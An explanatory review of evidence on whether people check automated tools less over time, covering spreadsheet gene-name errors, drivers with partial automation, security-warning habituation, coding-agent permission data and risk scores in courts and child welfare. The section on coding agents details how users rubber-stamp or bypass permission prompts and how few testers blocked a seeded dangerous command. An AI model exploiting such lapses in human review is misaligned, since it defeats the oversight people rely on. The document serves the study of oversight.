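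Converted gene names were still common more than a decade later. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016) describes a search of spreadsheets attached to papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. The share exceeded 20% in several leading journals, including *Nature*, possibly because their papers came with larger datasets.

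Some of the same researchers then tested whether their warning had helped. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) write that they had expected the problem to diminish after 2016, but the errors kept accumulating. In a post about the paper, the team reports that 3,436 of 11,117 articles with Excel gene lists from 2014 to 2020, or about 31%, had these errors. The second survey covered far more journals than the first, and its software also detected dates that Excel had stored as five-digit numbers, which the first had overlooked. The result therefore doesn't show that authors had become more careless between the surveys.

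*Gene Updater* (2022), which introduces a tool for repairing gene names, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols published in June 2022. These were individual files from selected journals, so the share isn't comparable with either survey's. But the errors were still reaching publication 18 years after geneticists had recognised the problem.

The surveys measure errors that survived into print, not how often authors, reviewers or editors checked. Some may never have opened the spreadsheets, while others may have looked through them and missed the dates. Converted names are easy to miss in a long list. If 30 of roughly 20,000 human genes are vulnerable, someone who reads 100 names at random from a complete list has about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of them. Searching the column for dates would find most of them in seconds, but only someone who knows about the problem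 would think to do it.

Many authors may also have had little reason to check the names. If they had done their analysis in other software and used Excel only to share the list, the converted names wouldn't have affected their own results. The errors would have caused problems for anyone who later reused the data.

The official body for naming human genes eventually renamed vulnerable genes so that Excel would not convert them. This prevents the error without anyone having to check for it, but only for the renamed genes. *Gene name errors* reports that Excel converted 1,544 gene names from many other species to dates when they were imported.

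### The missing long-term studies

No study has followed how the same people check search engines or spellcheckers over months. One of the closest substitutes, *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2017), lasted less than two weeks and measured students' self-reported urge to search, not whether they checked the results. The students searched for answers for more than an hour a day on six consecutive days. Before and after, they rated their urge to search when they met an unfamiliar question. Among the 31 of 40 who finished, the average rating rose from 3.66 to 4.48. The study had no comparison group, and students who had just spent six days searching may have guessed what the researchers expected.

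The browsing data from March 2025 record what the same 900 people actually did, but only for a month, and Chapekis and colleagues pooled the data instead of comparing each person's earlier and later searches. Following a similar panel for a year from the day a new kind of summary appeared could show whether individuals opened fewer sources as they got used to it. Researchers would also need to audit the summaries' accuracy every month, as with AI-drafted notes, and to separate trivial searches from important ones.

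## Drivers and computer users observed over weeks

Driving researchers have come closest to the kind of study that is missing for search engines. They have put cameras in cars and watched people who were new to an automated system use it for a month. These systems provide Level 2 automation, which controls speed and steering while the driver supervises and remains responsible for safety. They usually work, so the driver mostly watches, checking them by comparing what the car is doing with the road ahead.

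Drivers often have to notice problems for themselves. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed 6,206 times drivers took back control in ordinary traffic. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. Problems were also frequent at the time of the studies below. AAA (2020), the American motoring organisation, recorded 521 notable events in about 4,000 miles of test driving with several such systems, or about one every eight miles, which is roughly every eight minutes at highway speed.

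Recording where drivers look is the most direct way to measure their checking, but most of these studies relied mainly on whether drivers held the wheel or did something else, such as pick up a phone. Whether drivers hold the wheel is an imperfect measure of checking, because they can watch the road without holding it or hold it while their attention is elsewhere.

### A month with Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit road safety organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance to the car in front but leaves steering to the driver. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 with both adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane.

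After announcing the results in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the researchers found errors in how they had coded the Volvo videos. They recoded them and dropped the Evoque data, which had not gone through the same validation. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) therefore covers only the ten Volvo drivers. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

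The longer these drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to be disengaged. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less often. This may be because a driver who still has to steer has a constant reason to look at the road. But IIHS reports that only four of the ten drivers used cruise control alone once they knew both systems, and those four used it infrequently. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) separately analyzed ten drivers in *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, apparently using the Evoque data. Overall disengagement rose more with cruise control than in manual driving, but phone handling and hands-off driving rose only in manual driving.

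According to IIHS's published correction, the Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same ten people, reports a ratio of about 17 for a different comparison, between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks. Between the drivers' first two weeks of using Pilot Assist and their last two, the odds of having both hands off the wheel rose nearly tenfold, from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%. The ten drivers together had only about an hour of usable highway recordings with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks, so 6.2% is less than four minutes.

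### Three groups of drivers

*Rinse and repeat* added 19 people who drove the same two Volvos. Side tasks in this table include handling a phone or the car's controls, eating and grooming. Each cell gives the figure for weeks 1 and 2, then for weeks 3 and 4.

| Group | Hours recorded with Pilot Assist | Time on side tasks with Pilot Assist | Time on side tasks in manual driving | Time with both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist |
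|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original ten) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 0.5%, then 6.2% |
| B (ten drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 0.1%, then 0.0% |
| C (nine drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

At first, Groups A and B spent less time on side tasks with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. Group A's time on side tasks then rose to about its manual-driving level, so much of the change could be drivers losing their unusual initial caution. Group B's time rose well above the manual-driving level. Group C was distracted from the beginning and changed little.

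Drivers also used automation less in the second half of the month. Reagan and colleagues think some cautious drivers tried Pilot Assist and chose to stop using it. Less cautious drivers would then have made up more of the later recordings and raised the average.

Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, although the researchers had not planned to vary reliability. After the 2017 update, the automatic steering stayed on in places where it had previously cut out, such as curves and tunnels. The 2018 update made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. Groups A and B began with similar levels of distraction, although group B should have been more distracted from the start if better steering made drivers pay less attention. Group C was much more distracted, but its members also did more than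 twice as much highway driving, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups' training had emphasised its limits.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of this study, suggests that group C became distracted so early because its members spent so much time on roads where the system performs well. That would mean attention did depend on the system's reliability to some extent, but the study can't separate this explanation from the change in training.

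Within each group, the software stayed the same while behaviour changed, so any adjustment to reliability must have come from what drivers learned about it. Group A's 2.6 recorded hours with Pilot Assist amount to about 160 miles. At AAA's rate of one notable event every eight miles, the group would have had about 20 events, or two per driver. That is far too few for a good estimate of how often a system fails, though drivers may have learned more on journeys that weren't recorded.

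### Getting used to the car

Some of the increase in side tasks may be unrelated to automation. Volunteers in a borrowed car fitted with cameras probably behave well at first and then relax. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* found that side tasks increased over time, with no significant difference between driving with automation and driving without it. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, which alone could account for its later rise. In the Volvo trials, groups A and C also did more side tasks while driving manually as the month went on, but Pilot Assist was associated with a much larger increase in groups A and B.

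Studies that measure effort and eye movements show less decline than studies of side tasks. In the AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior*, driving with Level 2 automation took more mental effort than driving without it, which may mean that people were paying more attention to the road. Reagan and colleagues describe research by McDonnell and colleagues in which people practised with a Level 2 car for six weeks. Afterwards, driving with automation took less effort than it had before, but only on an undemanding stretch of highway, where relaxing is probably sensible.

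*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) measured where people looked over five drives. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time on every drive, but individual glances tended to get longer until the fifth drive, when the trend partly reversed. Longer glances matter even if the total time is the same, because the car travels farther before the driver looks back at the road. At 100 km/h, it travels about 28 metres during a one-second glance and 110 metres during a four-second one.

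Some owners say they consider reliability when deciding where to use automation. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one user of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system said they used it only on a section of road where it worked well, and another avoided using it on city streets because it made more bad decisions there. Several had learned to predict its behaviour, which made supervising it easier. A driver who knows where the system tends to fail can save her attention for those places, but an update may change where they are. Some participants said they needed time to adjust after updates. These accounts are from memory, and the researchers did not record how closely anyone watched the system.

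### Learning the timing of reminders

Many cars display reminders when a driver seems inattentive. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Sensors checked whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If not, a message and a flashing light appeared on the central screen. Warning tones followed if the driver did not respond, usually after about 15 seconds. If there was still no response, the car eventually slowed down and the driver could not use automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

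| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the silent first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

One driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects how that person changed. The other two rows suggest that drivers less often ignored the system's first message for long periods, but did more of what triggered it. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the screen was 9 points higher. They put their hands back on the wheel no faster than before, but took them off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers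 had learned how long they could do other things before the alerts escalated.

These recordings cover only the periods around reminders, so they can't show how much people watched the road over a whole trip. The reminders were a poor measure of attention. In 52% of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel before the reminder appeared. Drivers ended 126 reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road, mainly to the screen. Drivers looked at the road for 77% of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder but 56% of the time during it.

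The study doesn't show whether drivers were responding to how well Autopilot drove. The cars ran 12 different software versions during the project, and the researchers did not examine whether the updates affected behaviour. Drivers clearly learned the timing of the reminders, but they could have learned that equally well with a better or worse Autopilot.

### Security warnings over days and weeks

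Attention to a warning can also fade simply because the warning keeps appearing. Psychologists call this habituation, and the response usually recovers at least partly after a break. Researchers can rarely distinguish it in hospital records from a doctor's reasonable decision to ignore poor alerts. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation over several days and several weeks in two experiments, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

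In one study, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour on each of five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 computer security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed between viewings, for example by gaining a red background or a symbol, or by jiggling or zooming as they appeared.

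The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The daily average fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations each time they saw the same warning again, or about 0.76 fewer by the fourth viewing. By the next morning they had regained 0.37, about half of the day's drop. In the eye-tracking data, this recovery appeared to shrink as the week went on, but the brain scans did not clearly confirm it.

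Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline within a day by about a third, from a drop of 0.31 fixations per viewing to one of 0.20, but did not increase the overnight recovery. Fewer fixations don't necessarily mean less checking, since people may have recognised the warnings, as doctors may have done with the catheter reminder in Singapore.

The other experiment measured what people did. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to sell their browsing data. A student who installed such an app had either missed the permission or ignored the instruction.

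| Appearance of the warnings | Dangerous apps refused at the start | Dangerous apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so refusals can fall substantially without the constant interruptions that many doctors face. Breaks also helped the students. The odds that a student refused a dangerous app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, although this estimate is imprecise. At that ratio, a student who would otherwise refuse 55% of dangerous apps would refuse about 73% after a break.

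Part of the decline could have come from students learning that the warnings were false alarms, since none of them was harmed by installing a dangerous app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that it applied equally to both groups. False alarms therefore can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, which is better evidence that repetition itself made people less careful. They could explain the 11-point fall among students whose warnings changed, and a similar part of the fall among the others. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary both how often ignoring a warning led to harm and how the warning looked.

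People may start to tune out a warning before they have ever seen it. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning experiment, habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from notifications or required a different action.

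## Users of chatbots and coding agents

The students who installed apps for three weeks saw fewer than five warnings a day. A programmer using a coding agent may see that many in a few minutes, and the agent's developer can log how she answers each one. These logs cover far more people than the driving studies did, but they mostly record whether a user approved an action, not whether she checked it first.

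### What a permission prompt asks

A permission prompt shows a command or file change the agent proposes. The user can approve it, reject it, or tell the software to stop asking about actions of that kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that someone who has to answer every prompt can't start a large task and walk away.

A programmer can read a coding agent's approval prompt and approve the command because it looks like the last twenty, without checking it. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder called "output". To check the command, she has to know whether the folder contains anything she can't easily recreate, which the prompt doesn't show.

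Each approval prompt concerns a single step, so approval logs show only how a programmer handled the commands, not whether she checked the finished code. She could approve every command unread and still go through the code line by line before using it, or study every command and never open the code.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Users can also turn the prompts off, so that the agent carries out every action without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience, counted in sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

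Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise agents rather than stop supervising them. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent partway through. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a fall in manual approvals would be weak evidence of complacency, because users have shifted their attention from individual commands to how the work is going.

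The shift from manual to automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt a fixed share of turns in each kind of session, and both kinds have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic sessions grew from 20% to 40% of the total, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones. A gap that wide is possible, but it seems more likely that something else changed as well.

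Harder tasks may be one reason experienced users interrupt more often. Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on complex tasks, and acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder ones. A user whose habits stayed the same would then interrupt more often because her tasks had become harder.

Interruptions are also an imperfect sign that someone is watching for errors. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most often, in 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. If missing context and corrections made up the same 32% at every level of experience, they rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. But some of those users will have stopped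 the agent because they remembered a detail they had left out, not because they had found a mistake.

Anthropic's figures don't show how many turns deserved an interruption, so they can't establish whether 9% is enough.

### Defaults, selection and better models

When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code started everyone on manual approval. Programmers who would have preferred automatic approval from the first day had to find the setting, so part of the rise may only reflect people learning to use the software, a possibility Anthropic mentions.

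It also describes the rise as gradual and takes this as a sign that trust accumulates steadily. But the group average would also rise smoothly if each user switched permanently to automatic approval on a particular day, and those days differed from person to person. Some users may have switched because a single afternoon's use irritated them.

The users with the most sessions are also unusual. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the study on February 18, 2026, so nobody in it had used Claude Code for more than five months. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person would have to average about five a day. Most newcomers never work that intensively, and those who do may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

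Selection of this kind could produce the entire rise. Suppose one newcomer in ten goes on to become a very heavy user, and these people automatically approve 40% of their sessions from the start, while everyone else approves about 18%. The average among newcomers will be about 20%. By 750 sessions only the heavy users remain, and the average will be 40%, although nobody has changed their behavior. The rise probably reflects both selection and individual change, since many people do relax with a tool they know. Comparing the heavy users' first 50 sessions with their later ones would show how much of the rise comes from individuals changing.

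Anthropic also released new models between a heavy user's first session and her 750th, so she may have given the agent more freedom because it had improved. Comparing users in October with users in January who had the same number of sessions would help separate the effect of experience from the effect of the agent's improvement.

Anthropic has some evidence that better models weren't the only cause of longer turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across several model releases, but if better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each release. This is weak evidence about checking, though. Users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would blur any jump, and turns also get longer when people set bigger tasks. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds,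 and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents these figures as a sign that people can intervene less and get better results.

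This fits rational adjustment, because an agent that fails less often needs less help. But it doesn't show that the 39% fall in interventions was the right amount, because a doubled success rate can mean very different falls in failures. If success rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, and staff cut their interventions faster than failures declined. If success rose from 40% to 80%, failures fell by two-thirds, from 60% to 20%, and staff cut their interventions more slowly than failures declined. The two figures also cover different work, since the interventions come from all sessions and the success rate only from the hardest tasks. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so an error that both the agent and the user overlooked could have counted as a success.

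Interventions at Anthropic fell, while interruptions among other users rose with experience. The trends may differ because they were measured in different units, since a user can interrupt a larger share of turns but fewer times per session. For example, a user who interrupts 9% of turns in a 60-turn session does so 5.4 times on average. If a better agent finishes the job in 30 turns and she interrupts 11% of them, she does so 3.3 times.

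Whether supervising less is complacent also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents on its public API, the service through which other companies build on Claude, were irreversible. If the same were true of Claude Code, a user could undo most errors and would have little reason to inspect every command. But about one command in 125 would still be irreversible and deserve close attention, and people are bad at noticing things that rare.

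### Approval rates and standing permissions

Users approve 97% of permission requests and reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex but examine plans more closely.

Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, but each plan leads to many commands. At these rates, a user will on average reject more commands than plans whenever a plan leads to more than 13 commands. A task with one plan and 50 commands would bring an average of 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected commands. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a different approach, even when the plan is sound, whereas users rarely have a preference about the exact wording of a command. The 39% therefore reflects users' preferences as well as their checking.

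The approval rate also leaves out everyone who no longer sees the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some commands in Bash, a program that carries out typed instructions. About 5% had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A programmer who adds such a rule to stop prompts about routine tests may not realise how much she has permitted. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

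These settings are better evidence of reduced checking than the approval rate, because users can't check a command at a prompt that never appears. They also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. If the least careful users have turned the prompts off, those still answering them are more careful than average. If users have exempted the commands they consider safe, a larger share of the remaining prompts should be for risky commands, which makes approving 97% of them more worrying.

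Anthropic reports that the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. This growth does not necessarily mean that users are becoming less careful. A rule stays in force until someone deletes it, so the share grows as long as more people add a first rule than delete their last one. It would grow even if users at every level of experience were as careful as their predecessors.

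A user who writes a standing rule exempting all Python programs from approval makes one decision that covers thousands of later commands, including those from models that did not exist when she wrote it. She gets no prompts for these commands, whereas a user who skims her prompts may still notice one that looks odd.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic ran a seeded-error test to find out how many bad commands people let through. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the test rather than on their own projects. They thought it was a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but did not know what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

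Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in the session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Even the 17% is very low. Students in the app-store experiment refused 87% of dangerous apps at the start, but the researchers had told them which permissions to refuse. Anthropic's testers had coding tasks to finish, and nobody had told them to look for dangerous commands. Ordinary users are in a similar position, because the approval prompt doesn't show what could be wrong.

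If the testers rejected ordinary prompts about as often as real users do (3% of the time), after 50 prompts they were only slightly more likely to reject a clearly dangerous command than a harmless one. The real gap could be wider or narrower, because the testers may have answered ordinary prompts differently from people working on their own code.

The fall from 17% to 5% may exaggerate how much any one person's attention declined. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve everything immediately get through more prompts in the same time than those who read each one. If the dangerous command appeared after a set amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more of these fast clickers, who would probably have missed it at any point. Randomly assigning each tester a prompt number for the command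 would rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't describe how it chose the moment. It also doesn't give the number of testers in the late group. If there were 100, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

Some testers may also have noticed the danger but approved the command anyway, because they thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. That would make people seem less observant than they are with their own files. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual.

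The test covers a single session, so it can't show the effects of months of use. Anthropic published it in the article announcing that automated approval would become the default on several plans. The result supports that decision, especially since the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Commenting on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant prompts don't make people act safely, but pointed out that the automated check let 11% through.

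### Six months at a German institute

Surveys can follow the same people for longer than a test session. The three-wave pilot survey by Hümmer and colleagues covered six months and included questions closely related to checking. In each wave, students and staff received four mathematical problems: a simple percentage, a right-angled triangle, a probability question and an optimisation problem with constraints. Those who used ChatGPT for a problem rated whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

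The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest, the figures imply that about 82% of people believed their answer (34.6 percentage points more than got it right) and about 69% thought they could prove it (13.8 points fewer than believed it). The groups don't match exactly, because only ChatGPT users rated their confidence, but many people seem to have thought they could prove an answer that was wrong.

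This finding concerns skill and confidence, not how often people check. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess verification independently, and suggest that later studies test whether people can find the errors in deliberately wrong AI solutions.

The evidence of change over time is weaker still. The paper reports "declining verification confidence", with a figure of 68.1% for difficult tasks in the third wave, but part of this decline is between easier and harder problems rather than over time. Average ratings of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale between the first wave and the third, but the mix of respondents also changed. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%, and the share with postgraduate education fell from 62% to 52%. If 80% of staff and 60% of students felt able to prove an answer, the growing share of students would lower the overall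 figure by nearly 4 points without anyone losing confidence. Each wave had only 21 to 36 people, so a single answer moves a percentage by 3 to 5 points. The researchers ran no significance tests and call their results exploratory.

### A panel that became less willing to delegate

WRKdefined's podcast summary *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI* describes a much larger panel, with six surveys of more than 1,000 US participants over ten months. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI, most clearly personal ones, though their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. They also became less willing to disclose information to AI systems.

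The description matches *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, a project at Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien that asked about both delegation and disclosure, though it may not be the same panel. In *Handing over the Pen*, project researchers Luther and Kimmerle report that participants chose on a four-point scale how much AI help they would want with each of eight personal and professional writing tasks. In the first wave, people who found AI more trustworthy or more humanlike were willing to delegate more.

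Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports that the number of participants fell from 1,007 in the first wave to 434 in the sixth and last, so the group average may have changed partly because of who left. The paper's analysis of trust and delegation largely avoids this problem by comparing each person with their own average. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, a draft by Henestrosa (2025), also notes that the researchers recruited mainly AI users and that the participants don't represent the US population.

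WRKdefined interprets the decline as calibration, in which people adjust their reliance to what AI can do for them, rather than simple habituation. The decline counts against the idea that exposure alone makes people ever more reliant. But to show calibration, researchers would have to compare each person's willingness to delegate with how well AI performed the tasks. AI models improved between September 2024 and July 2025, so people who cared only about reliability should have become more willing to delegate. The decline for personal tasks may have had little to do with errors, since someone can think a chatbot writes excellent birthday messages and still want to write her own.

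People can also become less willing to delegate while checking less. For example, a woman might stop asking a chatbot for help with personal letters but start sending the work emails it drafts without reading them. The panel would record only the drop in her willingness to delegate.

What people say about delegation may also differ from what they do at work. In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of 1,106 employed US adults said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. The survey doesn't contradict the panel, which asked different people a different question a year earlier. But it suggests that a drop in stated willingness to delegate doesn't reliably indicate how much AI output there is to check.

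### Reviewing the finished code

When a programmer stops approving commands, the main human check may come after the agent has finished. Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. Some companies already focus human review on this stage. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose engineers receive finished pull requests from an agent working under automated approval. At Nuro, agents work overnight and deliver pull requests by morning.

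Anthropic reports that automated approval led business users who adopted it to produce about 25% more pull requests, which gives reviewers more to read. If their colleagues spent the same total time on reviews, each pull request would get about 20% less time. Reviews could then become shallower even if reviewers stayed just as conscientious. Reviewers could also become more efficient, or teams could assign more people to reviews, and the figure doesn't show which happened.

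Acceptance rates are no easier to interpret here than with permission prompts. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. But experience as a developer is different from experience with an agent. Experienced developers may accept more because they give clearer instructions and get better code, or because they recognise good code faster.

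To learn whether developers review less carefully after six months, researchers would have to follow the same individuals and record how much of each change they read and how many known faults they catch.

### Which results concern months of use

| Evidence | Period | Follows the same people? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with Claude Code | Up to five months | Not separately from changes in who remains | Automatic approval and interruptions |
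| Interventions at Anthropic | August to December | Reports averages, not individuals | Interventions per session |
| Approved prompts and rejected plans | One overall figure for each | No | Answers to requests |
| Standing permissions | A snapshot, with a recent growth rate | No | Settings |
| Dangerous-command test | One session | No, one dangerous command per tester | Blocking a seeded error |
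| Academic pilot | Six months | Partly, because members changed | Confidence in proving answers |
| US panel | Ten months | Yes, but more than half left | Willingness to delegate |

The studies that cover months measure settings, interventions, confidence or willingness, and the only one that measures whether people stop a known error covers a single session. They therefore don't show whether a user whose blocking rate falls from 17% to 5% in an afternoon will be far below 5% after half a year. That depends on how much her attention recovers between sessions. If it recovers fully overnight, she will start at 17% every morning, and her average after six months will be the same as in her first week. If she recovers only half of what she lost each day, as people did in the eye-tracking study of security warnings, she may start each week from a lower point. Running the dangerous-command test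 on the same people in their first week and again in their sixth month would show whether their blocking rate falls over months.

Other studies have followed the same users over time but measured something else. The MIT Media Lab's four-week study of 67 people, for example, tested how well they could judge news items without AI. Research on delegation to agents often doesn't follow people over time. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about hypothetical situations, and recommends longitudinal studies to find out whether they keep the same limits on an agent's authority after it has succeeded or failed at real tasks.

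## What happens when the tool is wrong or taken away

The effects of long use matter most when a tool fails, because the user must then notice the mistake or do the work herself. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave wrong advice to people who decide whether to investigate suspected child abuse, which researchers couldn't ethically do on purpose.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

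Workers at the county's hotline decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect deserve an investigation. In August 2016 they began using a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 from hundreds of pieces of administrative data. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the case for investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline. But faulty database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the real values, so some scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the workers' decisions.

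The workers often acted as if they had seen the correct score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated, so the extra investigations seem well chosen. The workers corrected scores that were too high less consistently. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool flagged and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

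De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the information the workers had. They heard the call and could open the county's own records, which still held the correct values. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well.

These results show what workers decided, but not whether they checked the scores. A worker who ignored the score and judged every case from the call and the records would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases, without noticing that any score was wrong. The scores did have some influence, since workers investigated 58% of the cases that deserved a flag before the tool was introduced and 71% afterward. The recalculated scores may also have exaggerated the workers' success. Some differed from the originals because information about a family had changed since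 the call, and an investigation could have produced that new information, making the case look underestimated in hindsight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

### Judges who stopped using the scores

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that their decisions changed markedly at first, but that the change wore off as they returned to their old habits.

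*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found a similar decline in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Defendants who scored just low enough for the tool to recommend an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cut-off, but judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

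The evidence from these courts and the hotline counts against the idea that people always rely more on a tool as they get used to it, but it doesn't show that the judges became better at checking. In Virginia, judges were lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may reject the recommendation while completely accepting the prediction.

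The kind of help a tool offers may explain why reliance faded in the courts while automatic approval grew among users of coding agents. A judge has to decide on a sentence anyway, so ignoring the score takes no extra effort and may save some. A programmer who rejects an agent's code has to write it herself or ask again. If this explanation is right, reliance should tend to grow when a tool does the work and fade when it only gives advice, as it did among the doctors who overrode a growing share of their alerts.

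### Updates that move the errors

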